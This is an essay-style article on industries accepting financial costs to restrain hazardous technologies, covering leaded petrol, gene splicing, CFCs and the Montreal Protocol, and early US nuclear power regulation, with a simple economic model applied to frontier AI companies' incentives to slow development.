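# Restricting hazardous technologies at a financial cost: nuclear power, other precedents and frontier AI

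## What it means to restrain a technology at a cost

Restraining a hazardous technology means deciding not to develop, sell or use it, or to do so later or on a smaller scale, because it may cause harm. Such a decision usually costs someone money. A manufacturer gives up sales, a utility writes off a half-finished plant, or customers pay more. Companies, scientists and governments have accepted such costs since at least the 1920s, over products as different as leaded petrol and genetically altered bacteria. Nuclear power is the main case because government policies on it have ranged from promoting reactors to making them slower and more expensive to build and, in some countries, outlawing them.

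Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has revived interest in these cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Anthropic has since announced a delay in its own training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Whether profitable industries have ever held back for long, and what made them do it, is therefore now a practical question.

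### Three forms of restraint

For comparing cases, "restraint" works better as a term for both indefinite and temporary decisions to withhold a technology, because parliaments sometimes repeal permanent bans and companies sometimes renew temporary halts. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the law site Verfassungsblog, uses the word only for indefinite decisions and treats delay as something milder.

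A firm or profession exercises self-restraint when it holds back before any law requires it to. It is the first to bear the cost, and it can reverse the decision at any time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the company did this voluntarily and is free to stop.

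Regulation that raises costs leaves the product legal, but the firm has to fit extra equipment, pass inspections or wait for a licence, and it sells less because it has to charge more. Such a rule can also make each remaining unit safer, which simply cutting sales does not do. If a requirement is expensive enough, it works as a ban even though no legislature voted for one.

Prohibition makes the activity illegal, either for everyone or only for new entrants. It binds competitors inside the country but not those outside it. The three forms often overlap. For example, a company that stops voluntarily a month before a ban takes effect has shown very little self-restraint.

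### What restraint costs, and who pays

The usual economic case for interfering with a profitable product rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside the transaction that causes them. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a polluter that weighs its own costs and profits but ignores its neighbours' medical bills. The full cost to society then exceeds the private cost, and the firm produces too much. Research has a positive externality because it adds to knowledge that other firms use without paying, so firms do too little of it. Restricting a technology can remove a harm and a benefit to outsiders at the same time.

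Economists have two standard remedies that stop short of restraint. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others. Ronald Coase pointed out that the affected parties might negotiate a solution, although Helbling notes that this requires well-defined property rights, low negotiating costs and no important uncertainty or hidden information. Neither remedy works well for a reactor accident that may never happen or a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure, because no one knows the right tax and the future victims cannot negotiate. When people cannot price the harm, they use restraint, which is a cruder tool.

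Restraining a technology can impose several kinds of cost. Compliance costs are what a firm spends to meet a requirement. Delay postpones revenue while interest accumulates on the money borrowed for an idle plant. Lost sales deprive the firm of the profit on units it no longer sells. Abandoned assets are factories, plants or research programmes that a restriction makes worthless after someone has paid for them. One kind of cost can lead to another. For example, a safety requirement introduced halfway through construction adds work and delays completion, which increases the interest owed, and the owner may eventually abandon the project and lose everything spent on it.

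The firm that first pays for a restriction may not bear the cost in the end. If its competitors are not restricted, it cannot raise its prices, and its shareholders take the loss. A monopoly whose prices are set by a public commission can often pass the cost on to its customers. If a government compensates the owner, taxpayers pay. People who would have benefited from the technology also lose out, but their losses are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any company's accounts. For example, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that trials that deliberately infected volunteers during the Covid-19 pandemic might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

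The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for its analysts (EPA, 2024) define the social cost of a regulation as the sum of all the opportunity costs it causes, meaning the value of whatever people had to give up because of it. This total excludes transfers, in which one group gains exactly what another loses. A company's reported loss can therefore be much larger or much smaller than society's.

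### Why a firm may want a rule that binds its rivals

Suppose two firms each sell 100 units a year of a hazardous product at a profit of $1 per unit, and each unit sold carries one unit of hazard. One firm stops selling. Its rival picks up 60 of the lost sales, and the other 40 buyers go without. The first firm has given up $100 a year to remove 40 units of hazard, or $2.50 for each unit removed. Of that $100, $60 is a transfer to the rival, so the industry loses only $40.

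If a rule stops both firms, each loses 100, as the first firm did when it stopped alone, but all 200 units disappear. Each firm's loss per unit of hazard removed falls to 0.5, a fifth of the first firm's earlier loss per unit. Customers are worse off, because 200 sales disappear instead of 40.

Whether restraint is worthwhile for a firm depends on *h*, the loss that the firm itself attaches to each unit of hazard, whoever sells it. This loss might come from damage to the industry's reputation, from a disaster that would ruin the firm too, or from conscience. Stopping alone is worthwhile if 40*h* exceeds 100, so *h* must be above 2.5. A rule that binds both firms is worthwhile if 200*h* exceeds 100, so *h* need only be above 0.5. If the rival has already stopped, the firm could sell 160 units by staying in the market (assuming customers switch in the same way in both directions). Stopping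 would then cost it 160 and remove 160 units of hazard, so it will stop only if *h* is above 1.

| Loss the firm attaches to a unit of hazard (*h*) | Stops alone | Stops if the rival has stopped | Wants a rule that binds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No | No | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 to 2.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A firm with *h* between 0.5 and 1 can sincerely ask for a law while refusing to go first. It would also break a voluntary pact, because the temptation grows from 100 to 160 once its rival is out of the market. If *h* is between 1 and 2.5, a promise may be enough, provided each firm can see the other keeping it. If *h* is below 0.5, the firm will oppose any rule, however much harm outsiders suffer, and only a government acting against the industry's wishes can restrain it.

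The economist Thomas Schelling found the same pattern in sport. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) starts from a magazine report that ice hockey players did not wear helmets because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage and others feared ridicule. Yet in secret ballots the players almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to a Taipei Times column on his work (2005). The parallel is only partial, since a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself.

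Self-interest alone can sometimes lead firms to hold back without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to advance, where getting too far ahead of safety research exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and mutual restraint is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, much as in the third row of the table. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until release builds a longer lead before its rival can respond.

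*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much less one AI company's restraint would reduce the danger than a common rule would. In the model, three companies race, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. If one of them slows almost to a stop, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three would reduce it to 6%, so the lone company achieves 27% of the possible reduction. In the paper's two-company example, it achieves 20%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked scenario, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative, so the comparison between lone restraint and a common limit is more informative than the probabilities themselves.

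Anthropic has publicly reasoned along these lines. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models outpaced its safety measures, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It still promises delay in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show their models are safe but cannot yet show the same for its own. That is roughly the position of a firm with *h* between 1 and 2.5.

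Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree privately to restrain a technology. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a company that pauses entirely of its own accord is unlikely to have joined a "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" under US antitrust law, but a pause agreed among competitors may look like a restriction of output. A public rule requiring the restraint avoids this risk.

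A firm may also ask for a rule because it would keep competitors out. Suppose a safety requirement costs every firm 50 a year, whatever its size. Our two firms would each keep half their profit, but a newcomer who expected to sell 40 units would stay out. When Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models in June 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that a firm fears the harm. It is better evidence if the firm gave something up before the rule arrived, or if the rule hurts the firm at least as much as its competitors.

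### Five questions for a past case

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future course of AI, has collected historical cases of what it calls "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses the term for cases where an actor "might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This is narrower than restraint in general, since it excludes, for example, a chemist who shelves a compound because it might blow up her own laboratory.

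Five questions help in assessing any possible example of costly restraint: whether there was a real incentive to continue with the technology, whether fear of harm was the reason for stopping, who paid, how long the restraint lasted, and whether the hazard fell.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, deliberate-infection vaccine trials, and geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by artificial means. The group cannot tell whether the incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and it calls this hundredfold uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance. By its figures, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for an outlay of $1 billion to $10 billion, but no company can charge for the cooling. It is also unclear whether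 the makers of the Covid vaccines would have earned more by finishing two months sooner. Some of the gain was certainly within reach, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and would like to spend less. But if no one in a position to act stood to profit, then no one held back, and we can learn little from the case about an industry in which the profits are plain.

The motive for abandoning a technology is harder to establish than the financial cost. Maas lists dozens of technologies that people abandoned or never built, many for reasons unrelated to danger. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both risk and expense, and it is difficult to tell afterwards how much each mattered. But Maas also warns that people underestimate how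 often restraint has happened, because they forget weapons that no one built or assume that they could never have worked.

Who paid for a restriction affects whether anyone could repeat the decision. A cost spread over millions of electricity customers provokes less resistance than the same sum taken from one company's shareholders. A restriction's start and end dates do not fully capture its duration, because its effects can continue after repeal. Industries usually learn to build more cheaply as they build more, and one that stops building for twenty years may have to learn again.

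Judging whether the hazard fell requires looking beyond the firm or country that stopped. In the two-firm example, 60 of the 100 units moved to the rival, so the reduction was 40 units. If the 40 customers who went without had bought a substitute half as dangerous, the reduction would have been only 20. Rare disasters are even harder to assess. If an industry averages one serious accident every 50 years, it has about an 82% chance of going a decade without one even if nothing has become safer. A decade without an accident after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked.

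## Voluntary stops in leaded petrol, gene splicing and CFCs, 1925 to 1996

### Leaded petrol

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell petrol containing tetraethyl lead. A small dose of this additive stopped fuel from igniting too early in the cylinder, so carmakers could build more powerful engines. It also cost less than alcohol or the other alternatives. The campaigning magazine Multinational Monitor (1990) points out that the name "Ethyl" avoided any reference to lead.

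In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey went violently insane. *Ethyl lead gas history* counts seven dead there, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. Kovarik, in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, puts the refinery's toll at five. New York City soon banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales in 1925.

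The Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington that May, and the Service published the *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) in August. At the conference's request, he appointed seven experts to report on the hazards of selling and using the fuel, by 1 January if possible. They delivered the *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926) on 17 January.

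The Public Health Service then let leaded petrol back on the market. It based this decision on physical examinations of petrol station workers the previous October, according to *Tetraethyllead*, a chapter in a LibreTexts online chemistry textbook. Most of the men looked healthy. Many had speckled blood cells, but nobody recognised this as a warning sign, and no test for lead in the blood yet existed. The committee found "no good reason" to keep prohibiting the fuel. Its strong recommendation for further independent study was ignored. The states received a common set of safety rules to adopt, *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*.

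Ethyl had an incentive to keep selling and stopped because of the deaths, although local bans would have reduced its sales anyway. The company and its owners bore the cost, but they lost less than a year of sales of a product introduced in February 1923. The hazard grew after sales resumed, because within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. The inquiry had looked for acute illness in men who had handled the fuel for three years at most. The harm that mattered later came from small doses that whole cities breathed for decades, and no one could have detected it in eight months.

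Restraint returned in the 1970s as regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded petrol for new cars with catalytic converters, starting with 1975 models. The original aim was to protect the converters, which clean a car's exhaust and are ruined by lead. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the eventual decline in lead largely to drivers replacing their old cars. Growing evidence that lead lowered children's IQ and raised adults' blood pressure gave the government a reason to reduce it faster.

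The industry objected from the start. Oil companies testified that the phase-down would make petrol unaffordable, and one additive maker claimed in 1973 advertising that the phase-down would waste a million barrels of oil a day, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011). EPA postponed its first limits on refineries, due in 1975, until 1979. The limits for large refiners were then as follows:

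| In force from | Grams of lead per US gallon | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 | All petrol |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All petrol |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| 1996 | Banned | |

The 1982 figure is higher only because refiners could no longer bring down their average by making more unleaded petrol.

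That year's rules also let refineries trade lead allowances. Suppose a large refinery makes 10 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.7 grams of lead in each. It has used 7 million of its allowed 11 million grams. A small refinery that makes 5 million gallons with 1.9 grams in each is 4 million grams over its limit. The large refinery can sell its unused 4 million grams to the small one, at whatever price they agree, and both comply. From 1985 refiners could also bank unused allowances for later. A refiner that used 0.3 grams per gallon late that year, when the limit was 0.5, could keep using 0.3 grams for the same number of gallons after the limit fell to 0.1.

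Trading made the limits politically possible as well as cheaper. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing them, and most refiners initially supported the idea. But several large companies had already paid for equipment that raised octane without lead. Newell and Rogers write that these companies realised they would do better if the limits stayed and small refineries lost their exemptions. *Leading the Charge*, a study of the scheme's politics, gives the same explanation and adds that the savings from trading mattered most because they created consensus. By the mid-1980s only the additive makers and the small refineries still opposed the phase-down.

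Refiners, and presumably motorists after them, paid for the change. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, EPA's analysis of the 1985 limits, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) found that higher refining costs made up virtually all of the cost to society. Newell and Rogers report that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without them. According to a summary in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, EPA estimated in the same analysis that benefits would exceed costs by $700 million in 1985, mainly through lower medical and car maintenance bills. When EPA reviewed 15 of its own analyses, it credited the much stricter lead standard with $6.7 billion in additional net benefits, more than any other recommendation. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers only 1985, when the first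 of the new limits applied for just six months.

The regulation did more than speed up an existing decline. Leaded fuel still made up about 45% of petrol sales when EPA ordered the 90% cut, according to Time's *Putting the Knock on Lead*. An EPA survey cited by Schwartz and colleagues also found that about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. Average blood-lead levels in the United States have since fallen by more than 75%. The ban took effect seventy years after the committee cleared the fuel for sale.

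### Gene splicing

In 1974, biologists paused their own research on gene splicing before it had produced anything to sell. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining genetic material from different organisms and copying it inside a living cell, usually a bacterium. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues worried that someone might make a disease-causing bacterium resistant to antibiotics, or put cancer-causing genes into a harmless one. The equipment fitted on a laboratory bench, so the work could be done in the middle of a city.

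In July 1974 they published a letter in three leading journals asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until the profession had considered the risks. David Baltimore, one of the group, recalled that even the simple scenarios they could write down "were frightening enough". In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended extending the pause for a time and matching the safety precautions for each type of experiment to its risk. In June 1976 the US government issued guidelines, based largely on their advice, for all research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

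The letter's moratorium therefore lasted seven months before Asilomar, and scientists waited almost two years for settled rules. The pause cost almost nothing in lost sales, because no products made with the technique were on sale yet. Genentech, the first company set up to exploit it, was founded in 1976, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale only in 1982. Researchers instead had to postpone experiments, use secure laboratories and risk someone else publishing first. The guidelines continued to impose such burdens after the pause ended. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on human insulin to a military laboratory in England, because the American rules required a level of containment that it could not get at home.

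Drug and biotechnology companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, but Genentech, Eli Lilly and others said they would. Congress was considering bills to make the rules binding on everyone, which gave the companies a reason to show that a law was unnecessary. None of the bills passed. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979 as research continued without an accident, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

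The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser dispute Asilomar's reputation as the model of scientists governing themselves in a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). On the evening that the NIH guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on whether the city should allow the research. A review board of citizens then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a ban if it could not agree on rules. Its proposals went further than the federal guidelines and included regular laboratory inspections. The city council adopted a local law in February 1977, and several other university towns held similar debates.

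Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that voluntary moratoriums have rarely if ever been enough by themselves, particularly once a technology leaves the laboratory. They also credit the Cambridge law with building the trust that helped the city become a centre of the biotechnology industry. If they are right, the restriction recovered some of its cost, although Cambridge also had two of the world's best universities and might have attracted the companies anyway. It is even harder to tell whether the pause reduced a hazard. No one has traced an epidemic to gene splicing, but we would expect that whether the precautions worked or the early fears were exaggerated. The relaxation of the precautions suggests that biologists came to believe the fears were exaggerated for most experiments.

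Biologists have since tried other voluntary limits. Companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members check customers and compare orders with the genes of dangerous microbes. They pay for the checks and lose the sales they refuse, while a rejected customer can try a supplier outside the group. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, called in the journal *Science* for researchers not to make them. The bacteria's molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The appeal had no legal force, and following it meant little immediate sacrifice, because the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

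### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were sold worldwide before anyone suspected them of causing harm. These non-toxic, non-flammable chemicals cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded plastic foam and cleaned electronic circuits. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the company's strategy (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

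In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. More of this light means more skin cancer and eye disease. DuPont responded with advertisements, quoted in Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of its conduct, promising that "should reputable evidence show" that the chemicals harmed health by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production", but this left the company to judge which evidence was reputable.

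For the next decade DuPont judged the evidence insufficient. It helped to fund research on the atmosphere, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. Some customers stopped using CFCs sooner. The household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove them from its sprays, and others followed. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and Smith estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business as a result.

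European governments rejected the American approach, and their manufacturers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US action. The action also left them with idle factories and unable to raise prices. In 1980, when EPA proposed to limit other uses, DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The scientific case then weakened for a while, as new reports from the National Academy of Sciences cut the predicted loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

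British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. The following year two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would seriously deplete ozone in almost every scenario. In September 1986 DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and backed an international agreement, arguing that only cooperation among countries would work.

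The American industry still opposed going first. Richard Barnett, writing in the New York Times that November, accepted global limits but warned that American controls alone "could significantly harm our competitive position". *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, which quotes the article, finds its tone strange, but we would expect it from a firm that wants a common rule and will not stop alone. The industry had learned from the aerosol ban how much acting alone could cost.

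Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 (Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban trade in goods made with CFCs. These clauses made it difficult for a producer to profit by moving to a country outside the treaty. The American ban had been weak because producers could profit by moving abroad.

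In early 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere since 1969. On 24 March DuPont said it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

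CFCs were a large business, but they made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales and earned little. Smith puts after-tax operating income at 3% of CFC sales in the early 1980s. If that margin still held in 1988, DuPont was risking about $18 million a year in profit. It later told shareholders that stopping production would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results".

### Why DuPont changed its mind

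DuPont's executives said that science had persuaded them. One testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, recounts that Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, told the New York Times that "it felt good" to be doing something important. Such statements are weak evidence, since any company would prefer this explanation. The timing is better evidence, because DuPont refused to stop in early March and agreed before the end of the month, and its commercial prospects can hardly have changed in three weeks. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had sat on the panel, and management accepted his recommendation within a week of the report. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, sees this as part of a wider pattern, in which a network of atmospheric scientists influenced the US government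 and DuPont, and through them everyone else.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had made the important decision in 1986, because regulation offered it a better business. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a handful of large chemical firms had the skill and capital to make them. Refrigerant made up so little of a refrigerator's price that appliance makers could absorb the increase. But no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont acknowledged this in its 1986 statement, complaining that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives" to bring substitutes into production.

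DuPont also had a head start. It patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigeration, in 1980, and its Freon chief spoke in 1988 of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. The size of the head start is less clear, because estimates of DuPont's early spending on substitutes differ. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts it at some $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, while Smith's figure of $3 million to $4 million a year would total no more than $20 million over the same five years.

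Patent counts suggest that substitutes were not ready before the treaty, contrary to the popular form of this argument. Dugoua counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. There were few patents before 1987, and the number was not rising. Afterwards, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by 135% with a more cautious method. The count climbed gradually over several years, whereas firms hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed.

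A 1988 Los Angeles Times article, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, supports her. It reported that DuPont thought replacements for refrigeration were at least five years away, and that a promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. The article valued the world market at $2.7 billion a year and noted that DuPont could lose its lead if HFC-134a failed its safety tests. DuPont also had not been investing like a company about to capture a new market. Until 1988, the share of sales it spent on developing substitutes was less than half its average for research, according to Smith.

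Dugoua's patent data rule out the possibility that DuPont already had a finished product to sell, but it could still have expected to be the first to make one. Falkner reports that the company revived its research in 1986, before the treaty, and then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor. Each sum was probably more than DuPont had been earning from CFCs in a year.

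Even for the three weeks in March 1988, it is unclear whether DuPont's managers believed the science or only expected regulators to believe it. They knew that the panel's findings would lead governments to tighten the treaty, and one of them argued that a rival would announce a withdrawal first if DuPont did not. A manager at the British producer ICI said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

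Most plausibly, DuPont stopped when it did because of the science and the laws that the science made likely, and it could afford to stop because of its prospects in substitutes. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the evidence was weaker and no one would pay for a replacement, DuPont had resisted every extension of the rules despite having made the same public promise. Its change of position is therefore good evidence that a firm will support a restriction that leaves it better placed than its competitors, as the large oil refiners did over lead. It is much weaker evidence of what a firm would do if the restriction threatened its main source of profit and it had nothing else to sell.

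The advantage turned out smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether, rather than wait for a new solvent. Congress taxed the extra profit that producers could make as CFCs became scarce, and limited some substitutes because they also damaged ozone. By 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives. Others faced costs too. Owners of existing equipment worried about keeping it running, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

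DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, seven years after its announcement, although it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986. It said that the US government had asked it to continue. By then governments had strengthened the treaty twice, turning the 50% cut into a complete phase-out, and the United States had set its own deadline of the end of 1995.

Dugoua calculates that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the Montreal Protocol. The treaty has ended 99% of global production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). HFC-134a, the substitute in which DuPont had invested most, does not harm the ozone layer, but weight for weight it warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide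 does.

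## Nuclear power from promotion to strict rules, 1946 to 1978

With nuclear power, unlike leaded petrol or CFCs, the US government created the industry and subsidised and regulated it from the start. Until 1975, a single agency did all three. The rules became much stricter only after utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors, so builders often had to alter plants they had already designed or partly built.

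### Why a reactor can melt after it shuts down

Nearly all power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from uranium fuel. Splitting uranium atoms heats the water, and the resulting steam turns a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. This decay heat is about 7% of the reactor's full output at first and still about 1% several hours later. A large reactor makes roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so its decay heat starts at about 210 megawatts, which is enough to melt the fuel if a pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away.

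Designers built in two main defences. An emergency core cooling system pumps in replacement water, and a containment building, often dome-shaped, surrounds the reactor to trap any radioactive material that escapes. According to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis by the American think tank IFP, cooling systems have to work even in a badly damaged plant, which adds heavily to construction costs.

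### The promotion years

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly and set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it, mainly for weapons. A second act in 1954 opened the technology to private companies. The AEC then had to make weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history by the present regulator's staff, concludes that these duties were incompatible within one agency. It says that the AEC put weapons and promotion first, and that the public gradually lost trust in it on safety as a result.

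Officials were in a hurry mainly because they feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would overtake the United States. The country's need for electricity was a much smaller reason. Utilities were more cautious because nuclear power was certain to cost more than coal power at first. The AEC therefore offered them research in its laboratories and seven years' use of nuclear fuel without charge. It also tried to avoid burdensome rules. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

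The AEC licensed each plant in two steps. It granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, even if parts of the design were unfinished. The utility then needed a second licence before it could load fuel. This let utilities start building sooner, but they spent most of their money before the AEC had settled every safety question.

A dispute in 1956 showed how the AEC's ambitions affected its judgement. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure that an experimental reactor planned within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo would be safe. The commissioners approved construction anyway, by three votes to one. Their chairman had already told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony. Congress reacted by requiring the advisory committee to publish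 its reports on licence applications and the AEC to hold a public hearing on each reactor.

These reforms became law in 1957 as part of the Price-Anderson Act, whose main purpose was to insure the industry. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get but too little for a serious accident. General Electric (GE) told Congress that without further protection it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. The act added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. No one had a reliable way to estimate the possible damage, and Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". Victims of a larger accident would have had to ask Congress for more.

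The act had the opposite effect to a Pigouvian tax, because it relieved reactor owners of liability for part of the harm they might cause. Before 1957, companies were voluntarily holding back from building reactors because they feared liability, and the government removed that fear so that they would build.

Utilities still ordered few reactors until GE offered one at a guaranteed price. In 1963 it agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $66 million, winning the contract over makers of coal-fired plants. Under this "turnkey" contract, the manufacturer paid for any overrun and the utility only had to turn a key to start the plant. Westinghouse, which had recently sold two subsidised reactors on similar terms, soon matched GE's offer. The two companies had sold 13 turnkey plants by mid-1966.

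The manufacturers lost heavily on the 13 plants. Utilities reported a total cost of $1.25 billion, but the plants probably cost $2.33 billion to build, according to a model prepared for the AEC and cited in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978). The manufacturers' loss would then be almost $1.1 billion. Montgomery and Quirk call such figures educated guesses at best, and a Westinghouse executive said his company had made a profit on two plants for which the model shows a combined loss of $91 million. Selling at a loss did attract customers. Utilities ordered about 30 reactors in 1967, all but one at their own risk.

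In *Where did the turnkey contracts go?*, Devanney blames the AEC for the end of fixed prices, because a manufacturer cannot guarantee a price if the regulator may change the rules after signing. This may explain why fixed prices never came back, but it does not fit the date they ended. Devanney says the problem was clear by 1968, and GE had withdrawn its offer in June 1966. Montgomery and Quirk suggest that the contracts had served their purpose once utilities believed large reactors would work. Utilities were then better placed than manufacturers to carry the risk of overruns because, as regulated monopolies, they could pass higher costs on to their customers.

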